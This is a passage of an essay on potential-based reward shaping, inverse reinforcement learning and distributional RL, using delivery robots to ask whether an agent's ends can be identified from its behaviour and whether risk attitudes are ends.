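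A defender of the mapping can accept this, because agents with different ends can behave alike. Three commuters may catch the same train every morning, one because she likes her job, another because she likes the ride, and the third because she dreads a reprimand. But the commuter who likes the ride would probably stay on past her stop if she had the day off, and the landing robot has no comparable tendency. It would lose 1 at every step if it stood still on the landing (0.9 × 10 − 10), and later penalties eventually cancel what it gains by arriving, wherever it goes next. It is therefore odd to say that the robot wants to be on the landing for its own sake, and an interpretationist would say that all three robots want to deliver the parcel. Other evidence may still distinguish them, such as what they do if the designer changes the discount factor but not their rewards.

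The theorem gives some support to Juechems and Summerfield, whose reward for a step is the amount by which it reduces the distance D from a goal. If the potential of a state is −D, that reward splits into two parts:

D(s) − D(s′) = [D(s) − γD(s′)] − (1 − γ)D(s′)

The bracket is a potential-based shaping reward, so in a task that never ends it doesn't change which policy is best. The rest is a small penalty at each step for still being away from the goal, equal to a tenth of the remaining distance if γ is 0.9. An animal that gets reward for approaching its setpoints therefore ranks its options exactly as it would if it received only this penalty. So the goal can be the animal's end, and the reward for progress towards it need not be a further end.

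De Font-Reaulx's account needs a small addition, because a reward signal that differs greatly from basic value, even on average, can still teach the right choices if its errors have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). An agent's good choices are therefore not evidence that its reward signal matches basic value.

### A final end or a starting guess

Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based shaping behaves just like a learner without shaping that starts from different value estimates. For example, suppose one Q-learning robot receives the landing robot's rewards, and all its stored numbers start at 0. A second receives only the original rewards, but both of its numbers for the landing start at 10, the landing's potential, and its numbers for the hall start at 0.

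On the first trip, the first robot goes forward and earns 9, so its prediction error is 9. The second earns nothing but reaches a place it values at 10, so its error is 0.9 × 10 = 9. With a learning rate of 0.5, both raise their value for going forward in the hall to 4.5. In the office, the first robot earns 0 and expected 0, while the second earns 10 and expected 10, so neither learns anything. If they had gone back to the hall instead, both would have had an error of −5.95.

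Whatever the robots experience, both tables change by the same amounts. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first robot's error through the reward. The second robot's higher starting numbers add γΦ(s′) to its error through the estimate for the next state and subtract Φ(s) through the estimate being corrected. The second table therefore stays higher by Φ(s) for every action in state s, which has no effect if the robots choose by comparing the numbers within a state.

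So a designer can describe the first robot's early interest in the landing as a final desire, because the landing itself brings reward, and the second robot's as a guess that the landing leads to something good. If the designer had used a potential of 30, the second robot's guess would have been far too high, and experience would have brought it down to 10. The first robot would have earned 27 for arriving at the landing and lost 20 on entering the office. Its desire for the landing would have done no more to make it stay there or come back than the second robot's mistaken guess did.

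People usually tell final desires from derived ones by whether evidence about consequences can change them, and by that test the landing robot's desire is derived. The mapping classifies it as final because the designer put the number in a reward that the robot keeps receiving, not in a memory that it began with. This is a real difference between the machines, and it would show if, for example, the designer stopped giving the shaping reward. But as long as the reward continues, the difference doesn't affect what the robot learns or does.

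Wiewiora's result requires the learners to have the same learning rate and the same experiences, and to choose actions by the differences between values, not by their size. Most ordinary methods choose this way, including always taking the highest-valued action, doing so with occasional random moves, and softmax, which favours higher values by degrees. A rule of staying in the charging dock unless some action is worth more than 1 fails the condition because it depends on the size of the values. Under that rule, the office robot would set out each morning, but the penalty robot, whose best prospect is 0, would never move. Wiewiora extends the result from Q-learning to related methods, but Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that it holds for every learning rule or for neural networks, in which changing one estimate also changes others.

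Planners have no starting guesses to correct, but a potential acts much like a value estimate in those that look only a few steps ahead. If a planner adds up shaped rewards along a path of n steps and stops there, the shaping terms sum to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), because the potentials of the states in between cancel. Φ(s₀) is the same for every path, and γⁿΦ(sₙ) is what MuZero's search would add if its value estimate for the last state were Φ(sₙ). The potential has no effect on the choices of a planner that looks to the end of the task.

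### Tasks that end

The proof requires the potential of the final state to be 0, or at least not to depend on what the agent did. Suppose the designer gives the street outside the side door a potential of 6, because the office has another entrance there. Taking the side door now earns 5 + 0.9 × 6 = 10.4, and since the task ends in the street, no later shaping reward cancels the bonus. The robot will prefer the side door to the delivery, which is still worth 9. Designers usually prevent this by setting the potential to 0 wherever a task can end. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this includes any state in which a time limit cuts off a training run.

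Long tasks create a different problem. A reward of 1 now has the same weight as a reward of 1/γⁿ after n steps, so the longer the delay before a bonus is cancelled, the larger the penalty must be. Forbes and colleagues tested a method that gives an agent bonuses for exploring and cancels them all on the last step. They used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents seldom find any without such bonuses. An episode could last 4,500 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the final penalty could be about 10¹⁹ times the bonuses. The agent soon settled on standing still and never scored a point. The method preserves the best policy in theory, but the agent could not learn that policy from such rewards.

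### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potentials as the agent learns. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that this is safe if the robot pays for leaving a state at the potential it had on arrival:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

Here Φₜ is the potential at step t. Suppose the robot earns 9 for arriving on the landing, and the designer then lowers the landing's potential to 0 before the robot leaves. The robot would keep the whole 9. If the designer kept raising the potential before the robot arrived and lowering it before the robot left, the robot would again gain reward by walking back and forth.

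This mistake can happen by accident. Many programs store past steps and learn from them again later. If the potentials have changed since, and the program recalculates the reward added for arriving in a state but not the amount subtracted for leaving one, the two no longer cancel. According to Bahrpeyma, recalculating both is sound at any one moment, but the learner then faces a slightly different task each time the potentials change. Bahrpeyma also cautions that if the potentials depend on the learner's own estimates, the guarantee applies to a larger process that includes those estimates, not to the original task.

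### Potentials for actions

Designers often want to recommend actions as well as states, so Wiewiora and two colleagues extended potentials to state-action pairs. The theorem then needs a correction, because each action's learned value falls by that action's own potential, which can differ between actions in the same state.

If the designer recommends going forward from the hall by giving that action a potential of 6, the robot learns a value of 9 − 6 = 3 for it. The side door has no potential, so its value is still 5. A robot that chose the action with the higher learned value would take the side door, against the designer's recommendation. To choose correctly, it has to add the 6 back first.

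Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to learn such potentials from any advice a person gives, such as a reward of 1 for each move right or down on a grid. They claimed that the agent could skip the correction if all the potentials started at 0. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-authored, showed that this was wrong. When an agent chooses an action partway through training, the sum of future shaping rewards still includes a term for the potential at that moment, which is no longer 0. The paper derived the right correction, but with it, good advice no longer sped up learning. It proposed gradually reducing the influence of the advice to zero instead.

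In Forbes and colleagues' experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, a method of this kind did well at first, but its scores fell as the bonuses faded out and did not recover. Their own method keeps the bonuses and changes one only when it would alter which action is best. If an action is worse by the game's own reward, the method lowers its bonus until it is also worse overall. If an action is as good as the agent's present policy, the method raises its bonus, if necessary, until it is no worse overall. All the versions they tried scored higher on average than the unmodified bonus, and the best version's improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.038). An agent trained this way can get more bonus from some courses of action than from others, much as someone can enjoy parts of her job without letting this decide what she works on. The guarantee assumes accurate estimates of which actions are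 better, which the agent lacks early in training.

### The same best policy, learned at different speeds

Potentials affect how long an agent takes to find the best policy. Wiewiora's equivalence implies that bad potentials have the same effect as bad initial value estimates. In tasks with a distant goal, estimates that are too low can make the time to find the goal grow exponentially with the size of the task.

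Müller and Kudenko showed that agents can fail to learn even with perfect potentials. They trained agents to cross a 25-by-25 grid, setting each square's potential to its true value. Every correct move then earned 0 and every mistake earned a penalty, as with the penalty robot. Agents whose value estimates all started at 1 or all at −1 did not learn the route within 100,000 steps, while those whose estimates started at 0 learned it quickly.

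If the penalty robot's estimates all start too low, at −10, and it tries the side door first, the estimate for the side door rises to −7. The other estimate stays at −10, so the robot keeps using the side door, which is a mistake, until a random move takes it to the landing. If the estimates start well above 0, every action turns out worse than its estimate, and the robot has to try all of them many times before it can tell them apart.

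Shaping can also reduce the reward for progress. If the landing has a potential of 10 and the next room has 11, moving on adds 0.9 × 11 − 10 = −0.1 to the reward. The next room would need a potential above about 11.1 for the added reward to be positive.

To correct for a mismatch between an agent's starting value estimates and the ordinary rewards, Müller and Kudenko shift the potentials of all non-final states by the same amount. This adds a constant to every reward except those for ending the task. When only the goal gave a reward, agents with the matching shift learned the best route quickly, and none of the others learned it within 250,000 steps. When each step gave a reward of −1, the matching shift lowered the potentials by 20, so ending the task brought an extra 20. Some agents then learned the route very quickly, but others kept returning to the square where the time limit had stopped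 an earlier run.

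## What behaviour can show about an agent's reward function

Someone who watches a delivery robot carry its parcel to the office every morning cannot tell whether it is the office robot, the landing robot or the penalty robot. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Engineers use it to get a reward function from demonstrations when they cannot write one by hand, and biologists have used it to study animals. Any reward function that produces the same behaviour is enough for copying an agent. But an observer who wants to know what the agent is after needs its actual reward function, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The observer also needs it to predict what the agent will do in a changed environment, according to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) in *Identifiability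 in inverse reinforcement learning*.

### From choices back to rewards

A robot that always takes the best action gives little away. It goes forward from the hall whether the side door's reward is 5, 8 or −100. A reward function that gives the same reward for everything also fits, because then every action is best. Researchers therefore often assume that the agent is noisily optimal, which means that it sometimes takes a worse action, and does so more often when the difference is small. In a common model, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

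P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here β (beta) measures how consistently the agent picks the better action. With β at 1, the office robot in the hall goes forward about 55 times for each time it uses the side door, because the two values differ by 4 and e⁴ is about 55. If the side door's reward were 8, the ratio would be only 2.7. An observer who knows β and watches for long enough can measure the difference in value between any two actions in the same room.

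She still cannot work out the rewards. The building has four of them, and she has measured two differences, 4 in the hall and 1.9 on the landing. Cao and colleagues proved that one number per state always remains free. If π is the policy she has observed, she can choose any function v and calculate

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where T gives the probabilities of the next state and λ (lambda), which is 1/β, measures how much the agent favours randomness. The result is the only reward function that produces the policy π and has v as its state values. If she sets v to 0 everywhere, the rewards come out close to the penalty robot's, at about 0 for going forward from the hall and −4 for the side door. Cao and colleagues note that many methods tacitly make a choice of this kind, and so assume that the agent considers only its next reward.

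*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes this as a fact about the model that no estimation method can overcome, and discusses the conventions that econometricians and machine learning researchers use to settle what behaviour leaves open. Assuming one reward in each state is enough. An observer who assumes that the side door's reward is 5 and that going back earns nothing will recover the office robot's rewards. If she keeps the 5 but assumes instead that entering the office earns nothing, she will recover the landing robot's rewards. If she assumes that going forward earns nothing in either place, she will recover the penalty robot's rewards.

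More observations of an agent in a single environment do not rule out potential-based shaping of its reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, ten times as many demonstrations cut the squared error in the weights to about a tenth. But its error measure gives little importance to differences that hardly affect behaviour. The paper also extends earlier results to continuous states and actions, where the ambiguity from shaping remains.

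### What each kind of evidence settles

An observer might have evidence besides the agent's choices. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what would remain uncertain about the reward function given unlimited evidence of each kind. The table applies their results to the three robots, whose trips all start in the hall.

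| Evidence | Shaping it leaves open | Separates office robot from landing robot? | Separates office robot from penalty robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | any potential, and any other change that keeps the same actions best | no | no |
| Noisily optimal policy | any potential | no | no |
| Exact return of every whole trip | potentials of 0 at the start | no | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trips | potentials that are equal at every starting state | no | no |
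| Noisy comparisons of parts of trips | none | yes | yes |

Most of these tests fail to detect shaping because it subtracts the same amount from the return of every course of action that starts in the same place. An agent's options in one room share a starting place, and so do whole trips. The return from a delivery is 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the office robot and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 for the landing robot, but 0 for the penalty robot. The exact returns therefore distinguish the penalty robot from the other two, but comparisons between trips do not, because every trip is worth 9 less to it.

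Parts of trips can begin and end in different places. Going from the hall to the landing earns the office robot 0 and the landing robot 9, while going from the landing into the office earns the office robot 10 and the landing robot 0. A judge who ranked these two steps by reward would reveal which robot's reward function she was using. Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones, because how often a judge makes mistakes shows how close two options are, while perfect comparisons show only which is better.

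Reward functions can also produce the same policy when they differ in ways unrelated to shaping. Skalse and colleagues let the reward for a step depend on where the step leads. Suppose the office is locked half the time and the trip ends at its door either way. A robot that gets 10 if the office is open and 0 if it is locked will act just like one that gets 0 if it is open and 10 if it is locked, because the trip's expected reward is 5 for both. The first robot has a final desire for an open office and the second for a locked one, but neither can affect whether the office is locked, so their choices never reflect the difference.

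### Watching the agent under other conditions

Cao and colleagues proved that observing a second agent can identify the reward function, apart from a constant added to every reward. This works for two noisily optimal agents that have the same reward function but different discount factors, or that act in environments where the same actions lead to different places, provided the two settings differ in the right way. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also examines two experts who differ only in their discount factors.

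Suppose the designer lowers the robots' discount factor from 0.9 to 0.4 and keeps their rewards the same. For the office robot, going forward from the hall is now worth only 0.4 × 10 = 4, so it takes the side door for 5. The landing robot still earns 9 as soon as it reaches the landing, so it goes forward. The robots behaved alike before because the designer had calculated the shaping rewards for a discount factor of 0.9, and those rewards no longer cancel at 0.4.

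The penalty robot also goes forward, so the observer can distinguish it from the landing robot only by its mistakes. On the landing, turning back is worse than entering the office by 1.9 for the penalty robot and 6.4 for the landing robot. With β at 1, the penalty robot turns back about one time in eight and the landing robot about one time in 600. In this building, any two different discount factors would be enough to determine the rewards.

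The method fails when the two settings are too alike. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this happens if shaping with one potential in the first setting and another in the second can produce the same rewards. Suppose every move takes a cleaning robot from an upstairs room to a downstairs room or back. A bonus for each step it begins upstairs would not affect its choices, since it spends every other step upstairs whatever it does. Rearranging the rooms or changing the discount factor would not reveal the bonus, as long as each move still changed floors. Cao and colleagues describe the general structure that causes this problem.

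### A building where the landing leads nowhere

We can test the robots without changing their reward functions by changing the building. Suppose builders seal the door between the landing and the office, so that a robot that goes forward from the landing stays where it is. The robots know about the change. For the office robot, this has the same effect as cutting the office reward to 0 had on the planner. Going back from the landing to take the side door is worth 4.5, so going forward from the hall is worth 4.05. Taking the side door from the hall is worth 5, so the robot does that instead.

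The landing robot still earns 9 for arriving on the landing, but then it loses 10 if it goes back and 1 for each step it stays. From there it also does best to go back and take the side door, which is worth −10 + 4.5 = −5.5. Going forward from the hall is therefore worth 9 − 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.05, so this robot takes the side door too, by the same margin of 0.95. The shaping theorem guarantees that the two robots' best choices match as long as the task does not end on the landing.

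If the task does end at the landing, reaching it earns the office robot 0 and the landing robot 9, so the office robot takes the side door and the landing robot goes to the landing. The theorem does not apply because it requires final states to have a potential of 0, and the landing's is 10. Ending the task early makes the robots choose between parts of trips, and that kind of comparison reveals shaping.

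Nobody watching the landing robot in the old building could have inferred that it loses 1 for staying put, because going forward always took it into the office. If that reward were 0, the robot would have behaved the same before the door was sealed. With the door sealed, it would go to the landing and stand there all day, because arriving is worth 9 and it loses nothing by staying. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, if rewards can depend on where actions lead, behaviour in one environment sets no limit on the average reward for an action whose consequences have since changed.

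Cao and colleagues avoid this by attaching each reward to a state and an action, whatever the action leads to. The drawback is that the office robot would still get 10 for going forward from the landing after the builders had sealed the door, and would spend the day pushing against it. However, an observer who wants only to predict behaviour may not need to determine the rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that observations from environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities can guarantee that a learned reward function will carry over to new environments, even if it is not fully identified.

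### An agent whose preferences change as time passes

The robots discount the future by the same factor at each step, but people seem to discount it hyperbolically. In one form of hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away is multiplied by 1/(1 + t), which falls steeply at first and then slowly. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a woman deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. Before she buys, she values the whole course at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she prefers it to staying at home. Once she has the membership, she values exercising and its benefits at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

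The same reward function can produce three kinds of behaviour. A resolute agent keeps to the plan she made at the start and exercises. A naive agent buys a gym membership, expecting to use it, but then goes home instead of exercising. A sophisticated agent foresees that she would go home and doesn't buy the membership. An observer who assumed ordinary discounting could explain the naive agent's choices only by concluding that she made mistakes or that she likes buying gym memberships.

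Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of naive and sophisticated agents cannot distinguish between reward functions that differ by a version of potential-based shaping. They also show that, in nearly every environment, some other reward function would produce exactly the same behaviour but different best policies for an agent with a different discount function, unless the two agents discount the first step equally. For example, the office robot and the landing robot behave alike with a discount factor of 0.9 and differently with 0.4. So even someone who knew everything the woman would do at the gym might be unable to say what she would do if she were more patient.

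### Preferences and planning

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call whatever turns a reward function into a policy a planner, which includes the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer then has to infer both the planner and the reward function from the same behaviour. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

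The robot that goes to the office every morning may want to be there and plan well. It might instead get a reward of 1 for the action it takes in each room and never look ahead. It might want nothing and follow a fixed rule. Or it might have a reward of −10 for the office and −5 for the side door, and always choose whatever it expects to be worst. Watching it in more buildings doesn't necessarily help, because a robot that plans well would do the same in all of them as one that has the opposite rewards and always chooses whatever it expects to be worst.

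Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out odd ones like these. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They show that, in any reasonable programming language, the odd explanations are among the simplest that fit, and that reversing both the planner and the reward function hardly changes the length. They also argue, without claiming to prove it, that a sensible account of a person would be longer, because it would have to specify details such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine.

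They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that she cannot get these "normative assumptions" from observation alone. They compare this to Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. But people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions.

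An observer who wrongly assumes that an agent is rational can mistake its errors for preferences. For example, someone who assumed that rats choose well would conclude that the heavily trained ones wanted pellets that they refused to eat. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that a learned reward can also absorb beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. If a commuter avoids a tunnel because she thinks it is closed, the learned reward may include a dislike of tunnels. According to Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues found that a mistaken model of how people choose can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards, but that the errors shrink as the model improves.

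### Is there a fact about which end is final?

Some philosophers will say that if no possible behaviour separates two reward functions, there is no fact about which one the agent has, and so no fact about which of its ends are final. On this view, the office robot and the landing robot differ only in how their designer divided the value of a delivery among the steps, without changing the total. The shaping theorem is the best support for this view because it covers every arrangement of the building, not only those that someone has observed. Skalse and colleagues add that noisy choices don't reveal the difference either. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) reaches a practical version of the same conclusion about games. Since it can be impossible to recover a player's exact rewards, the paper aims for rewards that lead to roughly the same best responses. An interpretationist would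 say that there is no further fact about the player's rewards to recover.

The theorem doesn't establish this if an agent's ends are found in what it stores. The office robot and the landing robot also make different choices if the designer lowers the discount factor or ends the task on the landing. Cao and colleagues' result about discount factors and Skalse and colleagues' result about parts of trips therefore support the view that the difference in their ends is real. An interpretationist can answer that a robot with a new discount factor is a different agent, which may have different ends. That is a fair point about people, since nobody can change a woman's patience and be sure of leaving everything else she cares about unchanged. It is weak for a robot whose rewards and discount factor are separate numbers in a program.

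She cannot give the same answer when the task ends on the landing, because ending it there changes only the building. The test is like asking whether someone would still want a thing if it led to nothing else. The landing robot would still choose the landing, which is a good reason to say that it wants to arrive there for its own sake. In buildings where the task cannot end on the landing, that desire never affects what the robot does.

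Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't support the view that there is no fact, because the same argument would apply to cases where there plainly is one. A mother who sits up all night with a sick child behaves just as she would if she hated the child and always did what she liked least, yet hardly anyone would conclude that there is no fact about whether she loves him. Interpretationists usually avoid this conclusion by requiring that an interpretation make the agent largely rational, which rules out the interpretation on which she hates him. But this requirement doesn't help with the robots, because the office robot and the landing robot are equally good planners.

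Looking inside an agent does not settle every case either. A robot that stores −10 for the office and chooses the lowest total differs only in sign convention from one that stores 10 and chooses the highest. If no other part of either robot treats negative numbers differently, nothing about the machines makes one of them hate the office. The office robot and the landing robot differ in more than notation, because the designer can remove the difference by changing one robot's rewards and leaving its planner alone. If she sets the reward for entering the office to 0 in both, the office robot will switch to the side door, while the landing robot, whose reward there was already 0, will keep delivering parcels.

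## Learning whole distributions of return, and whether risk attitudes are ends

The office robot and the landing robot had different rewards, but both took the action with the highest expected return. Robots with the same rewards can also choose differently. Suppose the recipient is out half the time, so that entering the office gives a reward of 20 or 0 with equal chance. Going forward from the hall then gives a return of 18 or 0, which averages 9, while the side door gives a certain 5. A robot that chooses by the average still goes forward. A more cautious robot with the same rewards and predictions might take the side door. The standard mapping divides what an agent wants between reward and value estimates, and this robot's caution doesn't obviously belong to either.

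### Learning the spread of returns

A Q-learning robot stores the 9 but not the 18 and the 0 behind it. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, argued that agents should learn the whole distribution of returns. They use a version of the Bellman equation that leaves out the averaging:

Z(s, a) = R + γZ(s′, a′)

Z(s, a) is the random return from taking action a in state s, and its average is Q(s, a). The reward R, the next state s′ and the next action a′ can all be random, and the equals sign means that both sides have the same distribution. To get the hall's distribution from the landing's, the agent multiplies each possible return by γ and adds the reward. Entering the office from the landing returns 20 or 0, so going from the hall to the landing and then into the office returns 18 or 0. If arriving on the landing also gave a reward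 of 1, the return from the hall would be 19 or 1.

The spread comes from chance in the world, and experience does not remove it. After a thousand trips, the robot may know the odds exactly, but it still cannot tell whether today's return will be 18 or 0.

Bellemare and colleagues' program, C51, fixes a row of evenly spaced returns and learns a probability for each. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, fixed the probabilities and learned the returns instead. Suppose the robot keeps two estimates for entering the office, a low one meant to have a quarter of the returns below it and a high one meant to have three quarters below it. After each visit, it moves both estimates towards the return it received. The low estimate goes up by 0.25 or down by 0.75, and the high one goes up by 0.75 or down by 0.25. If both start at 10,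 the low estimate falls by 0.25 per visit on average and gets close to 0 after about 40 visits, while the high one climbs to about 20. Their average is 10, the ordinary value of entering the office.

These programs learned distributions but still chose actions by their average return. They scored far better on Atari games than DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, and *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that there was little theory to explain why. One suggestion was that a network learns more from predicting many numbers at once. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) tested this on six games in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. Their program compared a single pair of samples in each update, which should have removed that advantage, but late in training it still scored about three times as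 high as DQN.

Bellemare and colleagues proved that repeated updates converge on the right distribution if the policy is fixed. If the agent keeps switching to whichever action has the highest estimated average return, its averages converge but its distributions may not. For example, if the side door gave a reward of 9, both routes would average 9, and the return from the hall could be either a sure 9 or an even chance of 18 and 0. The averaging robot has no reason to prefer either route, so a tiny change in its estimates could switch it from one to the other.

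### One distribution, several choices

To choose between distributions of return, an agent needs a rule for turning each one into a single number, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes as encoding a risk attitude. One cautious rule averages only the worst outcomes, those that make up a fraction η (eta) of the total probability. Economists call the result the conditional value at risk. If η is 1, it is the ordinary average.

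| Rule | Forward (18 or 0) | Side door (5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| average of all outcomes | 9 | 5 | forward |
| average of the worst 70% | 5.1 | 5 | forward |
| average of the worst half | 0 | 5 | side door |

The robot's choice changes when η is about 0.69. A robot that averaged only the best half of its possible returns would go forward even if the side door gave a reward of 17.

Dabney and colleagues' network makes such rules easy to apply. It takes a state and a number between 0 and 1, and outputs the corresponding point of the return distribution for each action. In the robot's hall, any number below 0.5 gives 0 for going forward and any number above 0.5 gives 18. The agent samples numbers from the whole range to estimate an average, or only from the bottom to be cautious. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same method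 for costs, but its agent samples from the top because the worst costs are the highest.

Dabney and colleagues trained agents with several rules on the six Atari games and compared their ordinary average scores. In Asterix and Assault, two cautious rules did much better than averaging, but one of them, which averaged only the worst tenth of outcomes, did worse in two other games. A rule that favoured good outcomes did significantly worse than averaging in three of the six. A rule that weights probabilities as people tend to in experiments scored almost the same as averaging. The researchers did not know why caution helped, but they suggest that it may keep an agent alive longer, which in many games lets it score more.

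If that is right, a cautious agent can get a higher average score than an agent that chooses by the average, because both are still learning. For the designer, the caution is then a means to a high average score. This leaves open whether it is a means or an end for the agent, which never compares its rule with any other.

Potential-based shaping does not affect these choices, because it changes the return of every course of action from the hall by the same amount, whether or not the recipient is in. With the penalty robot's potentials of 9 for the hall and 10 for the landing, going to the office returns 9 or −9 and the side door returns −4. The worst half of going to the office is now −9, so the side door is still better by 5. A robot with these potentials and a robot without shaping can therefore be cautious in the same way, although the standard mapping gives them different final ends.

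### The same choice from different ends

A designer who wants a cautious robot could keep the averaging rule and change the rewards, for example by paying the square root of each amount. Going to the office is then worth 0.9 × ½ × √20, or about 2.01, and the side door is worth √5, or about 2.24. The averaging robot now takes the side door, just like the robot that averages the worst half of its outcomes. Someone watching could say either that the robot cares less about each extra unit of payment or that it dislikes risk.

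She could learn more by putting each robot on the landing. The square-root robot goes into the office, which is worth 2.24 to it, because going back for the side door is worth only 2.01. The worst-half robot goes back because the worst half of the office's outcomes is worth 0 and the side door gives a sure 4.5. But the designer could also build an averaging robot whose reward for any amount above 5 is 5. The office is worth only 2.5 to this robot, so it goes back too.

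Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* describes two people who differ in this way. Both would rather have $50 than a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting something. In standard decision theory, a rational agent maximizes expected utility, the average of how much she values each outcome. This theory can fit both choices only if Alice and Bob each value the second $50 less than the first, which is false of Bob.

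Buchak argues that treating Bob like Alice also gives wrong predictions, which is a problem even if decision theory only needs to predict choices. She cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose someone always refuses a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $110, however rich she is. If she refuses because extra money matters less and less to her, she must also refuse a toss between losing $1,000 and gaining any amount, which hardly anyone would do.

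Buchak also uses a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. They also prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No values for the three amounts make both choices maximize expected utility. If nothing is worth 0, the first choice implies that 10% of the value of $5 million is more than 11% of the value of $1 million, and the second implies that it is less.

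### A third element, or a desire about chances

Buchak concludes that an agent needs more than ends and beliefs in order to choose. She also has to decide how far to put a guaranteed result ahead of the chance of a better one. Buchak represents this with a risk function r, which gives a weight to each probability. For a gamble with two outcomes, the formula is

value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

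where p is the probability of the better outcome and the outcomes are measured by how much the agent values them. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², going to the office is worth 0 + 0.25 × 18 = 4.5 to the robot, which takes the side door. The formula extends to gambles with more outcomes, and the same r fits the Allais choices if $5 million is worth twice as much as $1 million. The sure million is then worth 1 and the gamble with the 1% chance of nothing 0.99, while the 10% chance is worth 0.02 and the 11% chance about 0.012.

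The worst-half rule is too extreme for Buchak's theory. It gives no weight to any chance of 50% or less, so the robot would not care whether its chance of a delivery was 10% or 50%. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains that she requires r to be strictly increasing, so that a higher chance always counts for more.

*Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) raises the worry that a risk-sensitive agent's preferences do not match her own estimates of how valuable her options are. A robot that estimates 9 for going forward and 5 for the side door, and then takes the side door, seems to ignore its own estimate. Buchak can answer that 9 is an average, and the robot will not get a return of 9 on any morning. If the robot wants a return, it can use averages to choose between gambles, but it doesn't have to.

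The orthodox alternative is to include the risk in the outcomes. Finding the office empty after passing up a sure 5 may be worse than just getting nothing. If the robot's reward for an empty office were −9, going forward would average 0.9 × ½ × (20 − 9) = 4.95, and an averaging robot would take the side door. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. But if a theorist can add any feature of a gamble to its outcomes, expected utility theory can explain any choice, and we learn little from it about the person who made the choice. Including regret in Bob's outcomes explains his choice well only if he would feel regret.

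Stefánsson and Bradley (2017), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, agree that Bob's caution differs from Alice's need for $50 but think that it is still a desire. Buchak's 2013 book says that the risk function "corresponds neither to beliefs nor desires", but it also describes desires as the states that we try to make the world fit. Stefánsson and Bradley object that Bob's caution fits this description, because he tries to arrange the world so that he holds a sure $5 instead of a bet with the same average. On their theory, people have desires about chances as well as about goods, and Bob wants a half chance of $100 less than half as much as he wants $100. This also explains why a gambler who goes only by averages in the casino may take no risks with his health, since his desires about chances of money need not resemble his desires about chances of health.

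The theory also distinguishes between two kinds of uncertainty about whether a recipient is in. In one building, the recipient is out on half the mornings. In another, the robot thinks it equally likely that the recipient is always in or has left for good. Buchak's formula gives both buildings the same value on the first morning. Many people would prefer the first building because they prefer known chances, and Stefánsson and Bradley can explain this as a desire about chances. A learned return distribution describes only the first kind of uncertainty, and one trip to the second building would remove the other kind.

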